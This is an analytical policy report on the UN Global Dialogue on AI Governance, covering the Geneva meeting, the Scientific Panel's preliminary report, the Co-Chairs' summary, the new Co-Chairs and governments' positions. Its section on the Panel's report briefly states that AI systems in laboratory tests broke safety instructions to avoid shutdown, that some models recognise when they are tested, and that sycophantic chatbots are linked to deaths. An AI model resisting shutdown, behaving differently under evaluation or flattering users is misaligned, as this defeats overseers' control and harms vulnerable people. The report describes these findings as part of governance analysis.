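Governments did not negotiate a joint statement. When a journalist asked about concrete results, López pointed to the coming summary and to the AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and stakeholders list projects that others can join (United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, press briefing transcript). López also described the summary and the Panel's report as the basis for the common understandings of 2027. This gave the report a larger role than the resolution does. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, the UN launched another platform on the second day, the UN AI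 Resource Hub, while its work on AI was still scattered across many agencies.

### How many people and countries took part

Published attendance figures range from 2,200 to more than 4,000 participants, and from just over 100 countries to all 193 UN members. Much of the difference probably comes from mixing up registration, attendance and membership.

The higher participant figures date from the opening day. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, told the opening ceremony that more than 4,000 people had registered and that over 170 countries were represented, according to the UN transcript. Tammsaar gave the number as "nearly 4,000" in the hall and as more than 4,000 at the press briefing. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports lower figures from the Co-Chairs' September summary: more than 3,000 participants,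 delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations. The UN now also uses 163 for the number of countries. Most likely, several hundred people registered but did not come, and the organisers corrected the count afterwards.

All 193 UN members could attend the Geneva meeting, but about 30 sent no delegation. On the first day, Tammsaar compared the turnout with the full membership and told reporters, "we are not yet there". Guterres, however, told the hall that 193 nations were "stepping through" the door together, and Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that all 193 sat at the same table.

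The lowest figure, 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, comes from the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which attributes it to the Co-Chairs. The organisation applies the figure to "the process" in its other account of the same conversation, so it may refer to the months of consultations. The Co-Chairs' September figures are the best available for the meeting itself because they come from the organisers and postdate the event.

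### The Scientific Panel's preliminary report

The Panel had little time to prepare for Geneva. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as reported in Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The members chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. They wrote the report in about a month and a half, using data up to May, and released it on 1 July. They called it preliminary and plan a first comprehensive report for 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

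The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The Panel also cited a study that found the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months.

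Testing has become less reliable over the same period. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and some can recognise when they are being tested. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own products, so outsiders largely depend on their goodwill. AI agents plan and act with little supervision, and the Panel found no scientific guarantee that they will follow instructions. It warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

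The members called the resulting problem for governments an evidence dilemma. A government that waits for clear evidence of harm may act too late, while one that acts early has to act without that evidence.

The Panel also documented how few companies and countries control the technology. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The Panel cites a UN trade and development agency count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

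The Panel's findings on benefits were more conditional than its findings on capabilities. In India, AI helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. This saved thousands from blindness because clinics could already provide follow-up treatment. The evidence on jobs also varies by country. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel took this as evidence that AI's effects depend partly on institutions.

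The members linked sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to reinforce what users already believe, to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. They also found that sexual deepfakes disproportionately harm women and children, and that persuasive AI content at scale can weaken the shared sense of reality that democratic debate depends on.

Several of these findings weaken the contrast between governments that want capacity and groups that want safety. The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A country that trains its own evaluators, or builds good test data in its own languages, therefore serves both priorities. Williams and Cha could use this argument to bring the two camps closer, although it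 would not settle how to divide money between computing power and testing.

As its mandate requires, the Panel made no policy recommendations. At the launch, recorded in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. In Geneva, however, Bengio told governments that the current path was "seriously dangerous" and that they needed "to wake up". This language was stronger than what the 40 members had used together, and Bengio presented it as a personal opinion.

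### The dispute over the Panel's independence

Governments had already argued about the Panel's independence when they negotiated the resolution. They disagreed about how much influence they should have over it but broadly agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, criticised the Panel in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel. The researchers pointed out that the Panel had named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed the amounts or conditions, and had not published declarations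 of its members' interests. Its secretariat belongs to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy goals. The researchers stressed that none of this was evidence that donors or companies had influenced the findings.

They also objected to the report's method. The Panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus, but they said the report presented only consensus and smoothed over the disagreements. They said it criticised companies for testing their own products while relying on benchmarks and forecasts from those companies or people close to them. They also said it did not explain why it emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems.

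Critics were unsure whether governments could filter the report's text, as they do when they approve summaries from the UN's climate panel line by line. The Panel answers this in the report's disclaimer, stating that it had full discretion over the content and that the findings do not represent the views of the UN or any government. Ressa also told the Geneva meeting that the members answered to no government or organisation. These assurances do not supply the missing details about money and interests. Members already have to disclose their interests, so publishing the declarations would be a simple way to answer the criticism about interests.

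Ressa's account supports the critics on disagreement. At the launch, she described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists who have to agree move towards the centre and the most contested claims need the most negotiation. Readers learn what all the members could broadly accept, but not which stronger claims some of them wanted to make. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai saw the same consensus as the report's main value because experts from different countries had reached it so quickly.

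The complaint about emphasis is only partly convincing. Of the eight headings in the main chapter on evidence, two deal mainly with the capabilities and control of advanced systems. The other six cover concentration, unequal inputs and outcomes, the AI divide, the conditions for useful AI, information and human rights. Bengio emphasized advanced AI more in his public statements, which may have shaped how people read the whole report.

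### The Co-Chairs' summary of 8 September

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary nine weeks after the meeting. They identified four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development and innovation, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data, skills and institutions still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment, cooperation and access to technology are essential.
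- Everyone involved must consider human rights throughout the life cycle of AI, and the protection of children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so countries need stronger cooperation, with stakeholders involved, to make their approaches inclusive and interoperable, and the UN offers a distinctive place for that work.

Three of these areas closely match the thematic clusters on opportunities, divides and human rights. The cluster on safe, secure and trustworthy AI has no close match. The fourth area covers that cluster's second subject, interoperability, but the Co-Chairs did not mention testing advanced systems, common safety baselines or keeping control over AI agents in any of the four. Most groups other than governments had put safety first, Guterres had listed it first, and it was among the Panel's gravest warnings. Capacity, the governments'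 first choice, is in two of the four areas.

The Co-Chairs may have left out the safety of advanced systems because governments disagreed about it, or because too few had spoken about it to support a claim of convergence. Either way, Williams and Cha have much less to build on for safety than for capacity or child protection. If they only refined the four areas into common understandings, they would probably avoid a dispute but leave out the subject on which the Panel's evidence is most alarming.

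The Co-Chairs openly recorded differing views on scope, priorities and institutional forms, which cover most of what governments could disagree about. The submissions had already shown the split over priorities. As for institutions, the UN is one of several forums, and a government may prefer another for a particular task. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) lists the G7's Hiroshima process, the OECD's work and a series of AI summits that began in the United Kingdom.

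Most of the Co-Chairs' advice for 2027 was about direction. They wanted countries to move from having access to AI to being able to develop, shape and govern it, and noted calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. On 8 July, they had also told stakeholders that wider regional inclusion and institutional follow-through were tasks to take on before the New York meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Co-Chairs believed that bringing human rights into AI governance would take practical work rather than new declarations. Their successors will find it hard to follow this advice strictly if governments want the common understandings issued as a declaration.

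### How participants judged the result

In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had called for an inclusive and action-oriented process. In most assessments after the meeting, the Dialogue did better on inclusiveness than on action.

AI policy specialists discussed the Geneva meeting on 23 July at a closed event of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, and Tanner and colleagues summarised their views without naming the speakers. Several were positive on balance. More than one thought that governments from the global South had gained their first real opportunity to influence the direction of AI governance, and some welcomed that the Panel had taken the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract and the next steps unclear, partly because the UN was about to change its leadership.

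Aneja and Gupta praised the range of people the Co-Chairs had consulted, but thought participants had seldom identified the companies or governments responsible for the harms they described. In their view, the UN lacked the authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments, although researchers and affected communities had documented many of the harms years before. They also argued that the organisers, by placing the clusters on opportunities and access ahead of those on safety and human rights, had assumed that more AI is desirable in itself. The order is weak evidence for this, because the Co-Chairs' draft gave each of the four clusters two hours. The four areas of convergence are better evidence, since they emphasise capacity and omit safety testing.

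The United States took part in the meeting only at working level. It sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser on science and technology policy, who spoke there. Aneja and Gupta also wrote of the "absence of the United States", but in the same passage they described the country as outside or peripheral to the Dialogue, and "peripheral" is more accurate.

Joris de Mooij at the Center on International Cooperation concluded that the first round had established a universal process, tested its format and found areas of broad agreement. In De Mooij's view, the Dialogue has legitimacy because every country can take part, but the more countries that have to agree, the harder it is to get beyond the least that all of them will accept. Some participants in the July discussion also pointed out that the General Assembly's mandate gives the Panel three years to do its work, while the Dialogue is due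 to meet only once more.

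## The two ambassadors and their countries' record on AI

Neither of the new Co-Chairs is an AI specialist. Williams has more experience leading UN negotiations than Cha, a lawyer who became a diplomat only in September 2025. But Cha's country, South Korea, has a large AI industry, an AI law and several years of experience in AI diplomacy.

### Mutryce Agatha Williams

Williams became ambassador on 15 January 2024, after a career in the civil service, teaching and politics. According to SKNIS's *Dr. Mutryce Williams Officially Appointed as St. Kitts and Nevis Permanent Representative* (2024), a release from the government's information service, Williams worked on the team that managed the country's move out of sugar manufacturing and coordinated a UNESCO project on youth poverty. Williams later taught politics and advised Prime Minister Terrance Drew. Williams has a doctorate in public policy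 from Walden University in the United States, specialising in terrorism, mediation and homeland security.

Much of Williams's work at the UN has been about how the organisation runs. Williams co-chaired talks on reforming the Commission on the Status of Women, the UN's main intergovernmental body on gender equality. The Economic and Social Council adopted the resulting text by consensus on 19 September 2025, according to SKNIS's *St. Kitts and Nevis’ Ambassador to the United Nations Appointed Co-Chair* (2025). That text is the closest thing in either ambassador's record to the common understandings, because governments accepted it without a vote.

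In November 2025 Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, appointed Williams and Cornel Feruta of Romania to co-chair a working group on the Assembly's methods. Williams expected the group to also play a part in selecting the next Secretary-General. SKNIS reported in August 2026 that Baerbock had recognised Williams's leadership of this work. The recognition came at a lunch for all the ambassadors who had led the session's main negotiations.

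Williams was also a Vice-President of the Assembly's 80th session, which mostly meant chairing meetings when the President was absent. Williams presided over the election of judges to the UN's internal tribunals and, as Caribbean Focus (2026) reported, over the March 2026 meeting that received President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines.

The regional posts may be more useful for the consultations. Williams has chaired the UN caucus of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), and in January 2025 became chair of the 33-member Group of Latin American and Caribbean States. The group changes its chair often, so holding the post doesn't indicate special standing, but the chair has to find positions that both Brazil and the smallest islands can accept. On becoming chair, Williams named financing for development, sustainable development and climate action as critical issues, according to *St. Kitts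 and Nevis assumes Chairmanship* (2025), by the Consulate General of St. Kitts and Nevis in Toronto.

Williams also led the country's successful campaign for a 2026–2028 seat on the Economic and Social Council. The Council's president convenes the science and technology forum that will take place alongside the New York Dialogue, so Saint Kitts and Nevis has a role in both events.

None of these official accounts mentions any work on AI. Williams will therefore depend on the secretariat, the Scientific Panel and outside experts for technical advice, as most ambassadors would.

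### Cha Ji-hoon

Cha presented his credentials to Guterres on 18 September 2025, according to *Presentation of credentials* (Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea to the UN, 2025). He had practised law for most of his career. His CV, in the United Nations' *Le nouveau Représentant permanent de la République de Corée*, lists a law degree from Seoul National University and a master's from American University in Washington. In the 2000s he chaired the international relations committee of Lawyers for a Democratic Society, a progressive group, and advised South Korea's human rights commission and its national police on human rights. He later turned to business disputes. He has advised the Ministry of Justice on international investment disputes since 2011 and has been an arbitrator since 2018.

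He has learned from arbitration to hear two sides and test their arguments. Unlike an arbitrator, though, a Co-Chair cannot decide a dispute and must find wording that nobody will block.

South Korean critics doubted that Cha was ready for the UN. The Korea Times' *President’s pick for new envoy to UN raises eyebrows* (2025) called his experience of multilateral diplomacy thin for a post that two recent foreign ministers had held. Critics also pointed to his closeness to President Lee Jae Myung. The two had entered the state training institute for judges and lawyers in the same year, and in 2020 Cha joined the team defending Lee, then a provincial governor, in an election-law case. Kim Gunn, an opposition lawmaker and former diplomat, called the appointment "irresponsible".

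The opposition raised the matter again at a parliamentary audit on 13 October 2025. It wanted Cha to testify by video, but the ruling party refused. Foreign minister Cho Hyun replied that Cha had undergone rigorous screening, according to Asia Business Daily's *Qualifications of UN Ambassador Jaehun Cha Under Scrutiny* (2025), which misspelt Cha's given name.

These objections date from his first weeks in the job. When Rahman appointed him as Co-Chair, Cha had been in New York for 13 months, including the last months of South Korea's two-year term on the Security Council. His record was still shorter than that of Williams, who had been there for 33 months and had led two negotiations. But Cha's closeness to Lee could help him get decisions from the capital faster.

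Cha has the clearer public record on AI. On 5 February 2026 his mission, the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea to the UN, co-hosted a meeting on that year's AI diplomacy with the missions of Kenya and the United Kingdom and the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN. According to his mission's *Amb. Cha at "Multilateral AI Diplomacy"* (2026), he named three principles for the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue in his opening remarks: complementarity, a human-centred approach based on human rights, and inclusiveness. By complementarity he presumably meant that the UN should add to the work of other forums rather than repeat it.

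Participants that morning discussed several problems that Cha now faces. According to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), they agreed that the Dialogue's agenda had to be selective and phased, and found that countries shared no definition of harm, no safety thresholds and no methods of evaluation. Governments had also told the first Co-Chairs that they did not want to choose between innovation and safety, or between development and human rights. The summary does not attribute these views to individual speakers, so they are not evidence of Cha's own priorities. The discussion does show that he knew the process and some of its difficulties eight months before his appointment.

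The choice of Kenya as a partner may also matter. Kenya had negotiated resolution 79/325 for the Group of 77 and China, which will probably be the largest bloc in the consultations.

In a greeting on his mission's website, Cha lists AI-driven innovation among the global issues on which South Korea wants to play a constructive role. He also describes the mission's work as "pragmatic diplomacy centered on national interests". That is a normal aim for an ambassador, but he will have to set it aside as Co-Chair.

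When the appointment was first announced, the UN published only the two ambassadors' names and posts, and The Korea Herald carried no comment from either of them.

### One developed and one developing country

The World Bank classifies both South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as high-income, so they would not meet the rule of one developed and one developing country if income were the only test. Other classifications separate them more clearly.

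| Classification | South Korea | Saint Kitts and Nevis |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank income group | High income | High income |
| OECD | Member since 1996 | Not a member |
| Group of 77 | Left after joining the OECD | Member |
| Country groups at UNCTAD, the UN trade and development agency | Developed economies, since 2021 | Latin America and the Caribbean |
| UN list of small island developing states | Not on the list | On the list |
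| UN regional group | Asia-Pacific | Latin America and the Caribbean |

South Korea's place on the developed side is fairly recent. It was a founding member of the Group of 77 in 1964 and received foreign aid for decades. In 2019 it announced that it would not seek special treatment as a developing country in future World Trade Organization negotiations. In 2021 UNCTAD's members moved it to their group of developed economies, the first such change since the agency's founding. It still sits with the Asia-Pacific group in UN elections, where most members are developing countries, because membership depends on geography.

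Saint Kitts and Nevis counts as developing because of its size and its exposure to shocks. About 50,000 people live on its two islands, which makes it the smallest sovereign state in the Americas. One hurricane or bad tourist season can damage the whole economy, and a small population has to share the fixed costs of ports, power stations and data networks. But its high income limits its access to aid, and the OECD's donor countries took it off their list of aid recipients in 2014.

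The government has argued for years that donors should measure need differently. In September 2026 Jacinth Henry-Martin, its ambassador to the Organization of American States, asked partners to "look beyond per capita income", according to SKNVibes' *St. Kitts and Nevis outlines sustainable development push at OAS forum* (2026). The country is also testing the UN's multidimensional vulnerability index, which measures how exposed a country is to shocks and how well it can recover. ZIZ Broadcasting Corporation's *SKN Takes Center Stage at U.N* (2026) reported that a UN retreat had showcased the country's pilot profile.

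This argument could come up in the consultations. If governments agree to prioritize capacity-building, they may then have to decide who qualifies for it, and Williams's government has a direct interest in a test that does not rely on income.

### South Korea's AI policy and diplomacy

South Korea wants to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. Ha Jung-woo, who runs the presidential council on AI strategy, repeated this aim on 31 August 2026. He said the country also aims to speed up AI adoption in industry and government and to widen public access through a programme called "AI for All". Jie (2026), in *Korea’s AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*, reported that Ha wanted the council to move from planning to results that people could feel. The Korea Herald's report on Cha's appointment mentioned the top-three aim as background, so at least some South Koreans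 see the UN role as part of a national effort.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and must label its output. Those that provide "high-impact" systems, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage the risks and have people oversee the systems. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power have additional safety duties. The government delayed fines for at least a year to give companies time to adapt.

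Lawmakers combined these duties with support for the industry, including data centres and training data. The law covers several of the Dialogue's subjects, including safety, transparency and human oversight. Cha can draw on the experience of officials who have turned such principles into rules, although poorer countries may find the model too expensive to copy.

South Korea's AI diplomacy began in earnest with the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which it hosted with the United Kingdom. At the summit, sixteen AI companies, including one from China, promised to publish plans for managing the most serious risks of their models. Ten governments and the European Union also signed a declaration that set safety, innovation and inclusiveness as joint aims. South Korea held a wider meeting, the AI Global Forum, in parallel, according to the *Opening Remarks* (2024) of Cho Tae-yul, then foreign minister.

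President Lee has since put more weight on sharing the benefits of AI. *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump* (Audouin, 2026), on the South Korean government's website, reports that he stressed the "utmost importance" of sharing the fruits of AI with all countries at the G7 summit in Évian on 16 June 2026. He was speaking in a session on development aid, which rich countries had been cutting, and the leaders of India, Brazil, Kenya and Egypt were also guests. His position is close to what the Group of 77 has asked for. It also suits South Korea, which makes chips and wants foreign customers for its AI. Developing countries may therefore wait to see what the South Korean government is willing to fund.

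South Korea also leads the UN's work on military AI, together with the Netherlands. On 30 October 2026, two weeks after Cha's appointment, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted their resolution on the subject with 171 states in support. It was the third such resolution in three years, and this one provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). Committee texts normally go to the full Assembly for a final vote.

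That dialogue is separate from the one Cha co-chairs, which excludes military AI, but the similar names could still cause trouble. Russia voted against the first resolution in 2024, and in 2025 it insisted that the Global Dialogue exclude military matters. Cha has good reason to keep the two subjects apart, because a delegation that suspected him of bringing military AI into the Global Dialogue could use the exclusion to delay the consultations.

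### Saint Kitts and Nevis and the small islands

Saint Kitts and Nevis approaches AI mainly as a user of systems built elsewhere, and its government has concentrated on having a say in the rules and building basic digital skills. In September 2024 Denzil Douglas, the foreign minister, attended the US Secretary of State's meeting on AI and development, where participants discussed keeping AI systems safe, secure and trustworthy. SKNIS's *Senior Minister Dr. Denzil Douglas Attends AI Event* (2024) stressed ethical rules that would also benefit small island states. Two years later Geoffrey Hanley, the acting prime minister, called for developing countries, and small islands in particular, to have a meaningful role in shaping AI, according to ZIZ Broadcasting Corporation's *Hanley Urges Voice for Small States in AI Future* (2026).

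The evidence from within Saint Kitts and Nevis is mostly about digital policy in general. In November 2025 SKNIS reported that the first group of students had graduated from a government cybersecurity programme. When Henry-Martin described the national development plan for 2040, she listed energy, water, farming, housing and health among the main areas for investment, but not AI. She did ask partners for access to technology and specialised expertise, and noted that help need not always be financial.

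Other Caribbean governments and institutions have similar concerns. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union wants a common regional framework for AI, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026). A shared framework would suit states that cannot each afford a regulator with its own AI experts. The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reported that Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamian minister for innovation, warned that access to AI would mean little without the capacity to use and sustain it. He wanted small islands involved in international projects from the start, while there is still time to change the design.

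Caribbean leaders also took up AI safety at a special summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) described the summit's purpose as closing the gap between fast-growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them. Guterres called there for comparable evaluations, common terms and cooperation that draws on experience of serious incidents. He also wanted countries to be able to check that AI systems work safely in local conditions. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that a state unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, according to *유엔 사무총장 "AI 위험 관리 다자 프레임워크 구축해야"* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

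Mottley's argument could help Williams more than a technical briefing because, like the Scientific Panel's findings, it links safety to capacity. The Group of 77 may be more willing to accept a proposal to count safety testing as capacity-building from a Caribbean member than from a country that sells AI.

### Ties to the American and Chinese initiatives

South Korea was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative that began in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. South Korea is important to that supply because two of its companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the specialised memory that advanced AI chips need. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has no chip industry, was not a founding signatory.

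China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Gyeongju. Hosting the summit did not commit South Korea to the organisation. Saint Kitts and Nevis seems unlikely to join because it recognises Taiwan and has no diplomatic relations with China. Williams visited Taiwan with other ambassadors in December 2024.

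Both Co-Chairs therefore represent governments with closer ties to the United States than to China. However, South Korea trades heavily with China, and Saint Kitts and Nevis belongs to the Group of 77, which usually speaks jointly with China. Chinese diplomats have no obvious reason to distrust either ambassador personally, but they may look closely at any draft that resembles American or South Korean policy.

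### Why these two, and what each mission can offer

Neither the UN's notice nor The Korea Herald's report explains why Rahman chose these two ambassadors, so any explanation is inference. Williams had just led two reform processes and was already known to the Assembly's leadership. South Korea had shown interest in the Dialogue before it began, and its history as an aid recipient may make it more acceptable to developing countries than an older industrial power would be. Rahman had promised to focus the Dialogue on capacity-building for developing countries, and choosing Saint Kitts and Nevis, a small island state, fits that aim.

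Regional balance is a weaker explanation for the choice of Saint Kitts and Nevis. El Salvador, the developing-country Co-Chair in 2026, and Costa Rica, which helped lead the talks on the resolution, belong to the same regional group. Africa has more UN members than any other region but has not yet had a Co-Chair.

The two missions have very different resources. A small mission has a few diplomats to cover every committee, so Williams cannot assign a team to AI for seven months. South Korea can use a large mission in New York and specialists at several ministries in Seoul. The mission's staff have already done some of the public work. Edaily based its November account of the first consultation on information from them, and presented Cha as the person gathering governments' views.

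Staff matter most when someone has to turn dozens of statements into a draft overnight. A small state has a different advantage because few delegations suspect it of seeking commercial gain from the text. Its diplomats also know from experience how hard it is for two or three people to follow parallel meetings and late drafts, a problem many developing countries will have in these consultations.

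The obvious way to divide the work would be for South Korea to do most of the drafting and for Williams to do more of the persuading, especially among Caribbean states and in the Group of 77. This would use both Co-Chairs' strengths, but if South Korea's mission always writes the first draft, developing countries may start to doubt that the Co-Chairs are equal.

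## What governments disagree on as the consultations begin

Governments set out their positions on AI in Geneva in July 2026, and several have sharpened them since. They use many of the same terms, including access, trust and human oversight, but want different things from the UN. Because the consultations have no vote, Williams and Cha must find wording that even the least willing governments will not block.

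### The Group of 77 and the European Union

In Geneva, Uruguay delivered the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group asked for capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, with long-term support for universities, research centres and regulators that goes well beyond isolated training courses. It also wanted governments to put voluntary financing into practice. It accepted that transparency, accountability and human oversight are essential, but insisted that developing countries get concrete help to apply them.

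Speaking for the EU's members, Roberto Viola of the European Commission described the EU's approach as "grounded in international human rights law" and warned against a race to the bottom in which countries pursue technical advances at any cost (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). The EU wants the Scientific Panel to work free of outside pressure and stakeholders to participate fully. It also stressed timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness for frontier AI, the most advanced systems. It offered its risk-based AI law as experience others could draw on, although according to Tanner and colleagues it has just postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

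The two blocs also judge the Dialogue differently. The EU would count it a success if participants came away with a clearer view of the opportunities and challenges and were willing to keep working together. The Group of 77 would judge it by whether more developing countries had gained knowledge, infrastructure, financing and technology. A well-run meeting in New York could easily satisfy the EU without meeting the Group's standard.

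### Small and less-connected states

Many of the poorest and smallest countries belong to the Group of 77, but their ministers described more basic problems. Mali's minister said that AI cannot work without reliable electricity and a fast internet connection, according to the United Nations' unofficial transcript, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Chad's minister said the country had no general framework for AI and asked for cooperation suited to each country's means. The Maldives, which has about half a million people, urged the countries at the frontier to build AI "as a bridge, not as a wall", and wanted investment in data systems and institutions before new applications.

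Malawi's minister gave the clearest account of what new standards could mean for a country without the scale of richer states. The minister said others expect Malawi to meet the same high standards as those states, so it must either take unacceptable risks or fall behind.

These governments asked for more than aid. Mali wanted clear international rules that protect developing countries' rights over their data, and Somalia argued that no country or regional bloc could govern AI alone. A small state has little power to make a foreign AI company change its product, so it may gain more than a large state from common rules.

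### The United States

The United States has objected to the UN process at nearly every stage but has not left it. It let resolution 79/325 pass in August 2025, then took a harder line in the First Committee later that year. When it explained its opposition to a draft on military AI, it promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the 40 members of the Scientific Panel and voted against. Its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel, as did Russia and China.

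Five months later, the United States took part in the Geneva meeting only at working level. Its speaker, Katie Strickland, said voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to keep up. Strickland also offered partner countries the "full AI stack", meaning American chips, data centres, models and applications, through deals between countries, with no role for the UN.

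President Donald Trump gave mixed signals in November about limiting AI. On 9 November, he sounded open to some limits, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Ten days later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would not allow anything "to control and stifle" the technology.

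News reports differ on one important word of that speech. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that Trump opposed "globalist regulation", a phrase that would directly target bodies like the UN. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, has "robust regulation", which would also cover strict national laws. "Robust" is more likely, because the White House press pool also heard that word, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

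In either version, Trump was attacking regulation, and the common understandings would not regulate anyone, so American diplomats might accept a short text on voluntary cooperation and wider use of AI. They would almost certainly resist references to gender or the Sustainable Development Goals, and any sentence that gave the UN a continuing task. They could also let the text through and dissociate themselves from parts of it, as they did in 2025. Williams and Cha would then have an agreement that the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, had partly disowned.

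### China

China supports a strong UN role while building its own organisation. Jia Guide, its ambassador in Geneva, called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and wanted it to focus on capacity-building, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). Jia also defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products freely, without being forced to take sides. This was plainly a response to American efforts to keep Chinese technology out of partner countries.

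Less than two weeks later, China hosted an AI conference in Shanghai where 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, as Tanner and colleagues reported. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which need not compete with the UN. But it gives China somewhere else to take practical projects if the talks in New York stall, so China can treat the common understandings mainly as a statement of principles, such as sovereignty and the UN's central place.

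The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories after its June summit. Some governments are staying open to both groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and its president attended the Shanghai conference in July, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Such governments have reason to prefer UN wording that does not force them to choose.

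China has spoken more openly about AI safety with the United States than at the UN. In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called on the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In February, by contrast, China's delegate had urged the Scientific Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Jia did not discuss advanced systems in Geneva, but that proves little because the session was about AI divides. Still, China may prefer to discuss the most serious risks with the only country that has a comparable AI industry.

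### The November vote in the Second Committee

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relied on a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and the full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

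Much of the draft resembles what governments had asked for in Geneva. It supports the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). It also calls for wider access for developing countries, opposes a monopoly by a few states or companies, and leaves out military uses, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026). Russia also included a clause on human rights, but the United States and the EU still objected to the draft.

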